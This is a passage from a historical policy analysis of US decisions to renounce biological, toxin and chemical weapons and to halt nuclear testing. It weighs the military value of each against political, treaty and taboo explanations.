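| II | Only toxins made by chemical synthesis | Kissinger; DuBridge; David Packard, Laird's deputy |
| III | None, with research for defense only | Elliot Richardson of the State Department; Smith; Frank Shakespeare of the US Information Agency |

Gerard Smith, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, found the case for retaliating with toxins unpersuasive because the country already had chemical weapons. He also judged the political damage far too great. DuBridge (1970), in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser (DuBridge)*, preferred the middle option because it would satisfy most critics and still let the Pentagon develop toxins once chemists could synthesize them.

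Kissinger also recommended Option II. He was not convinced that toxins would be very useful militarily, but he told Nixon that the field was new and that the country should not give up a potentially useful weapon before learning more. He added that if the United States renounced one weapon made by chemical means, people would ask why it did not renounce them all. The wish to protect the chemical arsenal, which had been a reason to give up biological weapons in November, was now a reason to keep the option of using toxins.

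Nixon rejected this advice and renounced all toxins, however they were made. The White House announced the decision on February 14, 1970. Someone wrote "Option III" above Nixon's initials on a copy of Kissinger's memorandum. Mauroni's edition describes the handwriting as unknown, but Tucker and Mahan attribute it to Nixon.

The most likely reason is that toxins threatened to spoil the November announcement. McRae had warned that a plant growing bacteria for toxins would effectively return the United States to biological production, and Shakespeare thought this would undercut the whole effect of Nixon's statement. Option II would have avoided the bacteria, but it relied on a distinction between two ways of making the same poison, which few members of the public would have accepted.

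Toxins are a modest exception to the low-value thesis. They had almost no existing military value, which fits the thesis, but their possible future value was unknown, and the president's national security adviser, his science adviser and the Pentagon all wanted to preserve at least part of it. Nixon gave it up for political benefits, even though uncertainty is usually expected to make states hold on to a weapon, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest. The decision was probably easier because the country had so little to give up. The only toxin weapons that officials discussed were obsolete poison bullets, which the military was already removing from its stockpile, and Vannoy himself said that synthesizing toxins ranked too low to justify a crash program.

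### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain abandoned its offensive biological program in 1957, the year it first tested a hydrogen bomb. It did so quietly, so the wish for a good reputation cannot explain the decision. The decision fits the shift toward nuclear weapons that Poor Toulabi describes. But Britain also had an ally with a biological arsenal. When the United States gave up its biological program in 1969, Wheeler described that program as the only one in the free world. Britain could rely on its own nuclear weapons and the American biological ones, so its choice is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons alone are a sufficient replacement.

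The Soviet Union made the opposite choice. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Within about two years its leaders had created Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that worked secretly on biological weapons alongside older military laboratories. By the highest estimates, the program had a staff of 60,000 at its peak in the 1980s. Wheeler had measured the American stockpile in pounds, but Soviet engineers designed a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce about 300 tons of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilize.

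In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet biological weapons program continued through the 1980s, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it only in 1992. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had around 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than the United States had ever had, so it cannot have wanted biological weapons because it lacked nuclear ones.

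Redundancy is therefore not enough to make a state give up a weapon. This is consistent with the low-value thesis, which covers only the weapons that states do renounce. But anyone who uses the American case to argue that nuclear powers don't need biological weapons has to explain why the Soviet Union spent so much on them.

One possible explanation is that Soviet planners wanted biological weapons for purposes that nuclear weapons did not serve. According to former participants, planners intended some agents to sicken troops and workers behind the front, and others to kill survivors of a nuclear attack. The American staff had called the second use a credible but tenuous threat. Two governments with huge nuclear arsenals could reach different estimates of what biological weapons added.

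The Soviet Union could also sign a treaty, secretly keep its biological weapons, and gain much of the reputation that comes with renouncing them for as long as nobody found out. The American renunciation may even have made the Soviet weapons more attractive, since the United States could no longer reply in kind. Some Soviet officials, however, apparently assumed that the American program had continued in secret.

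Scientific and bureaucratic interests also mattered. Leading Soviet biologists promoted military work partly because it brought money and equipment to a field that Stalin's government had badly damaged. Once the program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them had an interest in its survival. The American program was small, and its military defenders were lukewarm. A weapon that adds little to a state's security is probably much easier to renounce when few people support it.

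The Soviet expansion matters for judging whether the American decision was safe. The United States had given up its biological arsenal, and its main rival responded by building a far larger one. No biological attack followed, as one would expect either if nuclear weapons deterred an attack or if Soviet leaders never seriously intended one.

### Do biological weapons really lack utility?

Mauroni thinks people dismiss chemical and biological weapons too easily. He argues that the superpowers kept them alongside their nuclear arsenals because their use would have significantly affected the course of a major war. In his view, they gave governments an option between conventional and nuclear fighting and helped American forces that expected to be outnumbered. This is plausible for chemical weapons, which act quickly on a battlefield, but much less convincing for lethal biological agents, because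 an epidemic that starts a week later does little to help a commander already facing defeat.

The skeptics' case is weakest on covert attack. Loomis thought the best use of biological weapons would be clandestine, and the National Security Council staff accepted that a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population. They also thought the country would be unlikely to detect the attack or the attacker. Nuclear deterrence does not work well against an enemy who expects to remain anonymous, so biological weapons have a use in covert attack that no nuclear arsenal can supply or fully prevent.

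Biological weapons could be valuable to a secret attacker, but that did not mean the United States needed its own. They would add almost nothing to the security of a state that wanted to deter such an attacker, because a government that cannot identify its attacker cannot retaliate with either germs or missiles. The staff concluded that the only useful responses were public health measures and perhaps better warning devices, and the renunciation allowed both.

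Advances in biotechnology since 1969 have weakened some of the old objections. Scientists can now alter microbes, which could in principle make them more stable, more resistant to treatment or quicker to act. Soviet scientists were already working on antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. A state could also reduce the danger to itself by vaccinating its forces against an agent it had designed. Control remains the hardest problem for any agent that spreads from person to person, as Curran and Eyal argue about enhanced pandemic germs. That objection does not apply to an agent like anthrax, which hardly spreads between people.

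The same advances reduce the value of keeping a stockpile, because a state that can rebuild quickly loses less by having nothing in storage. Wheeler's case rested on the difference between 30 days at Pine Bluff and the two or three years a restart would take. When Richard Pedersen of the State Department asked whether commercial plants could shorten that delay in wartime, Vannoy agreed that they might but warned that packaging and delivering the agents would be as hard as producing them. A modern state with a large pharmaceutical industry could probably make an agent faster than the United States could in 1969, but it would still have to find a way to deliver it.

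None of these changes makes a biological weapon better than a nuclear one at destroying a city quickly and visibly, so biological weapons are still redundant for the purpose Kissinger asked about. The redundancy argument is weakest for covert attack and for disabling people without killing them. In recent compliance reports, the United States assesses that Russia and North Korea, both nuclear-armed, maintain offensive biological programs. If those assessments are right, each government either thinks biological weapons can do something its nuclear weapons cannot, or has never carried out the kind of review that Laird asked for.

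## Chemical weapons and unreliable results in battle

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 but kept chemical ones. Most chemical weapons take effect quickly enough to be useful in battle, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, which the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote for that year's review. In 1991, Bush promised to give up chemical weapons too. If the low-value thesis is right, American leaders must have come to see less military value in them by then.

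### Why gas is unreliable

Gas drifts, so its effect depends on wind, temperature, humidity and terrain, whereas a high-explosive shell does much the same damage in any weather. The officials of 1969 thought this left considerable uncertainty about some agents. In the first British gas attack, at Loos in September 1915, some of the chlorine blew back and injured more than 2,000 British soldiers.

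Long-lasting agents can also hinder the army that uses them, because it will have trouble crossing ground it has contaminated. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, writes that mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, can contaminate an area for weeks, while most nerve agents disperse within hours (Spring (1991), in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*).

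Protective equipment limits the effect of chemical weapons more than the weather does. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group judged that trained troops could defend themselves reasonably well against chemical agents if they had adequate warning, masks, protective clothing and filtered shelters. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* rejects the idea that states avoid gas because it is useless, but even it describes gas as the easiest to defend against of the recent offensive weapons in the years after the First World War.

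Troops in protective suits and masks, however, move slowly and need more supplies, so gas can hamper an army without injuring anyone. It also hampers the army that uses it, because its own soldiers need the same equipment.

In the First World War, the effect of gas depended heavily on whether soldiers had protection. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine against French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks, and opened a gap about four miles wide in the Allied line. The Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it, and within weeks Allied soldiers had crude masks. Gas helped open another large gap at Caporetto in October 1917, where it killed hundreds of Italian soldiers whose masks gave them little protection.

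By the usual estimates, gas killed or injured about 1.3 million people in the First World War, roughly 4 percent of all military casualties. It killed about 90,000, or roughly 1 percent of the military dead. More than half of those deaths were Russian, and the Russian figures are partly guesswork. The American figures are more reliable but cover only the end of the war, when both sides were using gas heavily. Gas caused about 70,000 American casualties, more than a quarter of the total, but only about 2 percent of those soldiers died, compared with about a quarter of those hit by bullets and shells.

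Gas was a poor way to kill soldiers who had masks. But a low death rate does not by itself make a weapon useless, because a soldier with burned eyes may spend weeks in a hospital, and his army has to look after him.

### Where gas has worked

Iraq used gas against Iran from 1983 until their war ended in 1988. Many Iranian soldiers had no masks or badly fitting ones, and Iran could do little to retaliate with gas. After years of using gas mainly against infantry attacks, Iraq combined it with a large conventional assault in April 1988 and retook the Faw Peninsula in less than two days. It is hard to say how much the gas added, because Iraq also had far more tanks and artillery. In March 1988, Iraqi aircraft had gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people, most of them civilians with no protection.

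In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killed at least several hundred people, and more than 1,400 by the American government's count. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) called it the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in about 25 years. It gained the Syrian government little ground, since rebels held parts of Ghouta until 2018. A smaller chlorine attack in April 2018, which killed 43 people in the Ghouta town of Douma, may have achieved more, since the rebels there agreed to leave almost immediately. They had also endured weeks of bombing, so the chlorine was at most the last of several reasons they left.

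The latest evidence comes from Ukraine and concerns CS, a tear gas that police use against crowds. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which was still under negotiation when Bush made his promise, bans such agents as a method of warfare. In November 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, released a Ukrainian report on an attack of 20 September 2024. Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* places the attack near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine accuses a Russian drone crew of dropping a tear gas grenade into a trench held by Ukrainian troops.

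Laboratories approved by the OPCW found CS in samples from the scene, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The OPCW had already confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Laboratory tests cannot establish who dropped the gas, and the finding that Russia was responsible is Ukraine's own. Russia denies it, and its envoy claimed that the 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, though the OPCW considers Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

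Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 of Russian forces using munitions containing tear gas or other toxic chemicals. Even if the true number is much lower, commanders would be unlikely to keep using a weapon so often if it didn't help them. Dunya News also cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot at them in the open. Tear gas used this way kills almost nobody by itself, but it is useful because it exposes soldiers to gunfire.

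American forces in Vietnam used 1,600 tons of CS, a tear gas, in 18 months. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group credited it with forcing enemy soldiers out of fortifications that American troops would otherwise have had to storm with heavy losses or destroy with explosives. The group also noted that CS disabled only soldiers who lacked protection against it.

The value of gas therefore depends mainly on how well the opponent can protect itself. In 1969, the Soviet Union gave its troops more chemical defense training than any NATO country did, while the group rated American defenses marginal or poor and allied defenses even worse. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have gained more if both sides had used gas in Europe. The group also had good indications that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war assigned chemical warheads to about a third of the ground-launched tactical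 missiles and rockets. A weapon that helps a rival more than its owner is worth banning, but a state facing such a rival has a reason to keep some of its own until the ban takes effect.

### From the arsenal of 1969 to the promise of 1991

The military argued in 1969 that keeping chemical weapons would deter the Soviet Union from using gas first. If deterrence failed, supporters thought, a nuclear reply might be too drastic and a conventional one too weak. A reply with gas, even if it killed few people, would force Soviet troops into the same masks and suits that American troops already had to wear, and so remove the attacker's advantage in speed. Opponents answered that nuclear and other weapons were enough of a deterrent, and that the nuclear threat might even become more credible if the president had no chemical weapons to fall back on.

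Military leaders wanted to be able to retaliate, but the existing stockpile gave them little ability to do so. The stockpile held about 30,000 tons of agent, including 13,000 tons of mustard of the type used in the First World War. The stocks in Europe would have lasted six to ten days in combat, and the proposed 1970 budget included no money to buy lethal chemical munitions.

In November 1973 Seymour Weiss, who ran the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, wanted close scrutiny of whether the United States needed chemical weapons at all, according to the department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. Nixon then ordered a study of the options for chemical deterrence and retaliation.

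President Gerald Ford's 1975 executive order on tear gas fits the low-value thesis less well. It renounced first use in war except in defensive situations to save lives. American commanders had valued tear gas in Vietnam for attack as well as defense, so Ford was unilaterally giving up something useful. But the exceptions limited the military loss. In 1973, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, had asked for authority to use tear gas where it could prevent or delay killing and where civilians, American troops or nuclear weapons were in danger. Ford's order allowed much of this, and American troops had already left Vietnam.

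Support for lethal chemical weapons recovered in the 1980s, when relations with the Soviet Union were bad. Vice President Bush twice broke tied Senate votes in 1983 in favor of building new nerve gas munitions, and production began in 1987. Congress meanwhile ordered the Army to destroy the old stocks. The government was paying for replacements, so it clearly had not concluded that chemical weapons were worthless.

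The main arguments from 1969 had weakened considerably by May 1991.

| Reason to keep chemical weapons in 1969 | Situation in May 1991 |
|---|---|
| Deter a Soviet gas attack in Europe | The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had ended its military cooperation; Washington and Moscow had agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each |
| A conventional reply might be too weak | Mostly conventional bombing and a short ground war had defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons |
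| Force the enemy into masks and suits too | Still valid against an enemy with gas |
| Trade the arsenal for a good treaty | A treaty was close, and the American demand to keep a reserve stood in its way |

The end of the Cold War probably mattered most. Bush and Gorbachev signed the agreement on 5,000 tons in June 1990, two months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States removed its chemical weapons from Germany later that year. Both governments were therefore willing to give up most of their stocks before the Gulf War.

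The war may have changed the judgment about the last few thousand tons. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, published three days after Bush's announcement, reported a widespread belief that the war had proved conventional firepower more than adequate against a chemically armed enemy. Guided bombs made this more plausible, since a pilot who can hit a particular bunker has less use for gas, but they made up less than a tenth of the bombs the coalition dropped. The more serious problem is that Iraq never used its gas against coalition troops, so the war did not test how well they would have fought under chemical attack.

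Nobody was sure why Iraq did not use its chemical weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it might have stored them deep inside the country and run out of time to distribute them. Iraqi leaders may also have feared American retaliation, and they could not know what form it would take. According to Price and Tannenwald, American officials had effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons. If fear did restrain Iraq, it may still have been fear of nuclear as well as conventional attack.

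Bush drew a different lesson from the war. In his statement of 13 May 1991, he presented it as proof that "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten innocent people with chemical weapons for as long as the weapons existed. He did not discuss there whether American forces still needed theirs. Two months earlier, the White House (1991) had cited Saddam Hussein's use of gas against his own citizens when it tightened export controls. In public, then, the administration justified its policy by the benefits of eliminating every country's chemical weapons.

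Those benefits had grown because a treaty was within reach. The United States had wanted to keep a small reserve after the treaty took effect, to retaliate against a country that had not joined. The administration admitted that the position was extremely unpopular among the delegates in Geneva, and only the Soviet Union supported it. Bush dropped the demand immediately. His other two promises still depended on the treaty.

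If the talks had failed, the Army would still have destroyed the old weapons, because Congress had told it to. It was already planning to finish by 1999, though the work took until 2023. But the United States would have kept its newer munitions and its right to retaliate. The part of Bush's offer that still had some military value therefore depended on the treaty, as one would expect if states are reluctant to give up valued weapons unilaterally.

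In August 1991, Spring urged Bush to withdraw his offer to give up the reserve and to keep a small arsenal for retaliation. He argued that a ban could make chemical weapons more valuable to countries that ignored it, because law-abiding countries could no longer reply in kind. This is a sound point about how rivals might react, and it is why American negotiators had wanted a reserve. It is weaker if conventional weapons can punish a gas attack just as well. Bush also proposed that treaty members refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with nonmembers, which would make it harder for nonmembers to acquire chemical weapons.

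The United States had come to value its large chemical stockpile less before Bush's decision, since the 1990 agreement and the order from Congress both came first. The evidence that it also valued the small reserve less is weaker. The administration was still insisting on the reserve shortly before May 1991, and the idea that the Gulf War had made it unnecessary was largely inferred by observers afterward. Bush may simply have decided that a treaty was worth more than the reserve.

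Bush's own views may also have influenced the timing. In his January 1993 *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bush 1993), he described a "deep and abiding personal interest" in banning chemical weapons and recalled presenting American proposals in Geneva as vice president. But he had cast his votes for new nerve gas during those years. His interest in a ban led him to give up the weapons only after the Soviet threat had faded.

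### Taboos and military culture

In acoup.blog's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that chemical weapons, like zeppelin bombers, "don't work, at least within our modern tactical systems." Gas works best against unprotected soldiers who stay in one place, whereas the strongest modern armies carry masks and train to keep moving. For those armies, carrying more explosives is usually a better use of the same trucks and aircraft.

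The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue instead that the pattern of restraint since the First World War required a taboo, a shared belief that decent states do not use certain weapons. They point out that military experts have never settled whether gas is useful and have often rated it highly.

One history of the taboo against chemical weapons begins with the Hague conference of 1899, where delegates banned gas shells that nobody had yet developed. Most delegates thought the ban unimportant. The ban applied only in wars between its members, and every major power except the United States and Japan ratified it, according to NDU Press (2020). After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. The public believed them and wanted gas banned.

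At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a ban on the first use of gas, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like any other weapon. The resulting treaty never took effect, but diplomats reused its gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In this account, gas became stigmatized through a series of chance events that had little to do with how well it worked.

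If there is a taboo against gas, states should sometimes refuse to use it even when it would help them and nobody could retaliate. Price and Tannenwald list several wars in which gas was not used even though they see no threat of retaliation in kind, including Korea, the French war in Algeria and Vietnam. (Vietnam is an exception only if tear gas counts as a chemical weapon.) They also say gas would have been extremely useful in the Second World War at Dunkirk, on D-Day and in the American assaults on Pacific islands.

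Dunkirk and D-Day are not very strong evidence that gas had high military value. Gas would have been valuable on the beaches before the enemy reacted, but retaliation would have made it much less so. Germany and Britain could both bomb each other's cities with gas, so either side might have lost more from retaliation than it gained on the beaches.

The Pacific war is much harder to explain by low military value. Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been highly effective, and Japan could not retaliate against American cities. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking Iwo Jima in 1945. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers. The Allies considered this acceptable, but some thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. A difference in military usefulness can hardly explain that distinction.

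Some officials feared retaliation against allies. In 1942 British commanders worried that Japan might use gas in India, which had poor defenses against it. By 1944 they no longer considered India at risk, so this fear cannot explain restraint in the last year of the war.

*Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyzes a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91 percent supported using chemical weapons against Japan, including 67 percent who favored them only in retaliation and 24 percent who would have used them first. Most of these soldiers accepted a limit on first use even in a total war, which supports the taboo explanation, but they were still willing to use gas in retaliation.

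A taboo would also lead governments to hide or excuse their use of gas. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it endorsed the general rule against it. In 2013 both sides in Syria denied responsibility for using chemical weapons. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) took this as a sign that the attack was strengthening the taboo, but Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons for years afterward. Russia denies using tear gas in Ukraine. Low military value does not predict these denials, but they are fairly weak evidence of moral restraint, because a government that fears sanctions or air strikes would also deny the attacks.

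Jeffrey Legro's explanation is that each armed service has a culture, a set of beliefs about the right way to fight, and neglects weapons that do not fit it. His *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) compares how Britain and Germany reacted to accidents and violations involving submarines, bombing and gas. A theory based only on a weapon's usefulness would not predict that officers would hide or explain away an enemy's provocation.

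In August 1940, twelve German bombers hit London by mistake. Churchill sent about 100 bombers against Berlin the next day, and the restraint on bombing cities collapsed. Legro attributes this partly to the Royal Air Force's faith in strategic bombing. The restraint on using gas, however, survived several incidents. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939 and killed several German soldiers, but the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it and stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the released gas contributed to many deaths. The Allies tried to keep the gas secret.

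Legro's explanation fits all seven British and German cases in his comparison, although he had to judge each service's culture from the same period he was explaining. He also quotes officials who thought gas useful. After trials in December 1939, British officers described it as potentially of great value.

But Legro's own evidence can also support the low-value thesis. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff refused to replace some of their bombers' explosives and incendiaries with gas, because they knew the existing bombs worked. This was a judgment about marginal value, since each gas bomb would have replaced a conventional one. The German army relied on fast armored attacks, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its advance. Legro (2000) adds in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that shortages of raw materials and early conventional victories led Germany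 to give gas lower priority, and that fear of Allied retaliation influenced at least the German armed forces.

Culture may still have distorted these judgments. Legro thinks the Royal Air Force was too attached to its bombing campaign to see how badly it was going, and therefore underestimated the alternatives. If so, culture led British officers to think gas had low value, which in turn explains why they were content to do without it.

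Price and Tannenwald make a similar argument about taboos. They ask why states thought gas was useless, if they did. Armies that did not expect ever to be allowed to use gas had little reason to train with it or learn to use it well, and an army gets less out of a weapon it has not prepared to use. A stigma can therefore lower a weapon's value long before a government gives the weapon up. This adds to the low-value thesis because it means that low value does not always come from the technology itself.

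The stigma against chemical weapons does not alone explain the American decisions. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and still kept chemical weapons for the rest of the century. The stigma was also strong in 1969 and 1983, when American leaders chose to keep or modernize them. It probably mattered more in Geneva, where other governments' objections to an American reserve made it harder for Bush to insist on one.

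Tannenwald's main subject is nuclear weapons, which nobody considers ineffective. The United States did not use them in Korea in the early 1950s, when it had far more of them than the Soviet Union, or against Iraq in 1991. She and Price believe a small nuclear weapon could have been effective on the battlefield in Iraq. If they are right, low military value alone would not predict such restraint. These cases suggest that a taboo can stop a government from using a valuable weapon, but they give no reason to expect the government to give it up. The American nuclear stockpile grew enormously during the years when, according to Tannenwald, the taboo was taking hold.

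## Nuclear test explosions and the means that replaced them

When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, it kept the weapons. It lost only what its scientists would have learned from further explosions and what those explosions would have shown other governments. Most of the computer simulation came after the halt. This weakens the common claim that simulation had already made the explosions unnecessary, which would have supported the low-value thesis.

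### What a test explosion provides

A modern thermonuclear weapon has two stages. In the first, called the primary, high explosive squeezes a shell of plutonium until its atoms begin to split. The heat ignites a little hydrogen gas inside, and the burning gas releases neutrons that make the plutonium split much faster, a process called boosting. Energy from the primary then sets off the second stage, called the secondary, which usually produces most of the yield (the total energy released). If the primary is too weak, the secondary fails and the weapon delivers a small fraction of its intended yield.

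A nuclear test can show whether a new design works, or whether age or manufacturing changes have spoiled an old one. It can also expose missiles and electronics to a real nuclear blast, so engineers can learn how to protect them. And it sends a political signal, since other governments can detect the explosion and conclude that the weapon works.

In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, George Miller (2025) argues that test explosions contributed less to confidence in existing weapons than outsiders assume. Miller was responsible for more than a dozen tests as a warhead designer and later directed Livermore, one of the three American weapons laboratories. He writes that the laboratories almost never tested a weapon the way the military meant to use it, and never ran enough tests to calculate reliability statistically. Instruments outside the bomb could show its yield but rarely why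 it had worked. Designers filled in the rest with calculations and non-nuclear experiments, then made a judgment.

Tests mattered most for new designs. According to Miller, the most serious question until very late in the testing era was whether an untried concept would work at all. The value of testing therefore depended heavily on how fast designs were changing.

### The halt of 1958–61

Nuclear weapon designs were changing fast in 1958, when the United States and the Soviet Union first stopped testing. The United States had exploded its first thermonuclear device only six years earlier, and its designers were trying to make warheads small enough for submarine-launched missiles. The country set off 77 nuclear explosions in 1958. Computers at the time could run only crude models of a bomb.

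The laboratories looked for a substitute even then. They ran hydronuclear tests with so little nuclear material that the yield, by Miller's account, never exceeded that of four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. These tests could help show whether a weapon was safe if its explosive went off by accident, but not whether it would reach full yield.

The first Polaris submarine warhead illustrates a risk of stopping nuclear tests. It went to sea in 1960 with a mechanical safety device that made up for a flaw in the primary. In the mid-1960s, the Navy found that the device could fail and turn the warhead into a dud. More testing before 1960 might have produced a primary that needed no such device, although it was inspection of stored warheads that revealed the device's fault.

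President Eisenhower had made the American halt to testing depend on Soviet restraint and progress in negotiations. The halt lasted less than three years. Both countries resumed testing in September 1961, the Soviet Union first, and in 1962 the United States carried out nearly 100 tests, more than in any other year. This fits the idea that states do not give up valuable activities for long. But the Berlin Wall had gone up the month before testing resumed, and such hostility might have ended the halt even if the tests had been worth much less.

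### Who stopped the tests in 1992

By 1992 the United States no longer needed to test new weapon designs, because President George H. W. Bush had announced that it would not develop any. In July he also limited the number, purpose and yield of future tests. The remaining purpose of testing was to keep existing weapons safe and reliable. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1992) still called underground testing "an essential element" in keeping the nuclear deterrent credible.

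Congress disagreed, and in June the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt. In August the Senate voted 68 to 26 for the plan that became law, with 17 Republicans in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the legislation irresponsible, and the White House threatened a veto. In March, Miller, then in charge of Livermore's weapons program, had told a House panel that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing.

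Supporters attached the testing halt to a $22 billion spending bill for energy and water projects. The bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that President Bush wanted, which may help explain why he signed the bill a month before the election. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called the testing section "highly objectionable" because it made American tests depend on another country's actions instead of American needs. He promised to seek a new law allowing a modest number of tests, but then lost the election.

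Congress created the program that replaced testing in a law of 30 November 1993, 14 months after the last American test explosion. The law, now in the United States Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021), gave the program $157.4 million for its first year and called for better computer models, powerful lasers and other experiments above ground. The largest of the lasers was not finished until 2009. Simulation is therefore a much better explanation of why the halt in testing lasted than of why it began.

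Senators gave other reasons for suspending American tests. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia and France had already suspended their own tests. The Democratic leader, George Mitchell, wanted to strengthen President Boris Yeltsin against Russian officers who might rebuild their arsenal. Others hoped to discourage new countries from building nuclear weapons. These are all benefits of renouncing tests, and they had grown since the Cold War ended.

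When President Bill Clinton extended the halt in testing in July 1993, he said in *The President's Radio Address* (Clinton 1993) that a review had found the weapons safe and reliable. He accepted that more tests could bring some further improvement, but thought they would undercut efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to test. He promised to "explore other means" of maintaining confidence in the weapons, which confirms that a substitute for testing was not yet in place.

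Clinton's reasoning closely fits the low-value thesis. But he had campaigned for a test ban, and Bush's officials, who had studied the same arsenal, valued the tests more. In 1969 even the Joint Chiefs had conceded that biological weapons mattered less to them than chemical ones. Nobody in Bush's administration made a similar concession about testing, but Bush asked for only a minimal number of tests, whereas the country had set off roughly 15 a year in the 1980s. The two sides therefore disagreed about a fairly small remaining military value.

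### How much confidence survives without tests

In 1995 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, examined the remaining value of nuclear testing. Its panel included Seymour Sack, who had designed weapons at Livermore. The panel's report, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its weapons. It based this conclusion on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years.

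The panel examined each weapon's performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield expected from its primary and the lowest yield that would be sufficient. All the margins were adequate, and engineers could widen them by simple means, such as replacing the boost gas more often. Past defects that had required nuclear tests to resolve came mainly from incomplete design work, and the panel thought the laboratories had corrected those defects.

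The panel also asked what smaller explosions would add, since a treaty might have allowed some of them.

| Yield of the test | What the United States would learn |
|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT | At best, that an accidental detonation would not cause a nuclear explosion, which needed no further proof |
| Up to 100 tons | How fission proceeds before boosting, a partial and possibly misleading guide |
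| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites, which gives some confidence in the primary's full yield |
| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a very serious defect works |

Tests with yields of about 500 tons were the most tempting, but they would have had to continue indefinitely to help much, because the weapons that most need checking are those rebuilt decades later with new parts. Drell and colleagues thought the money and effort would be better spent on inspecting the weapons, understanding how they age and widening their margins.

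Critics noticed that the panel's chairman, the physicist Sidney Drell, seemed to have changed his mind. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, he had supported the opposite conclusion as recently as 1992. This may be partly because he had led a 1990 study that favored safer warhead designs, which would have needed testing, whereas the 1995 panel assumed that there would be no new designs. The critics also pointed out, correctly, that the panel thought small tests could add to long-term confidence, so testing still had some value, though not much.

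Eight days after the date on the JASON report, Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, supported a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. He also ordered officials to certify the weapons every year, and said he would be prepared to test again if they could no longer do so. The United States thus kept the option to resume testing in case the panel was wrong.

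### What took the place of explosions

The laboratories still rely on past nuclear tests, checking their simulations of those tests against the recorded measurements. In the testing era, designers often had to adjust their programs separately for different tests, even within one family of designs. Miller reports that one program can now match test results for whole categories of warheads, though no single approach yet reproduces every American test.

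The best example of progress is the solution to a puzzle from the 1960s, when calculations seemed to show that energy was disappearing in nuclear tests. The puzzle remained unsolved through three decades of further explosions. Scientists solved it after 1992 with new theory, better simulations and non-nuclear experiments.

New data come partly from subcritical experiments, in which scientists use high explosives on plutonium or similar material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 between the 1992 halt and August 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

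The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to heat and compress materials to conditions found inside an exploding weapon. In December 2022, it ignited a small capsule of fusion fuel. Scientists can measure such experiments in far more detail than they could underground nuclear tests. They use the data in simulations on computers that, by Miller's estimate, are ten million times as powerful as those of 30 years ago.

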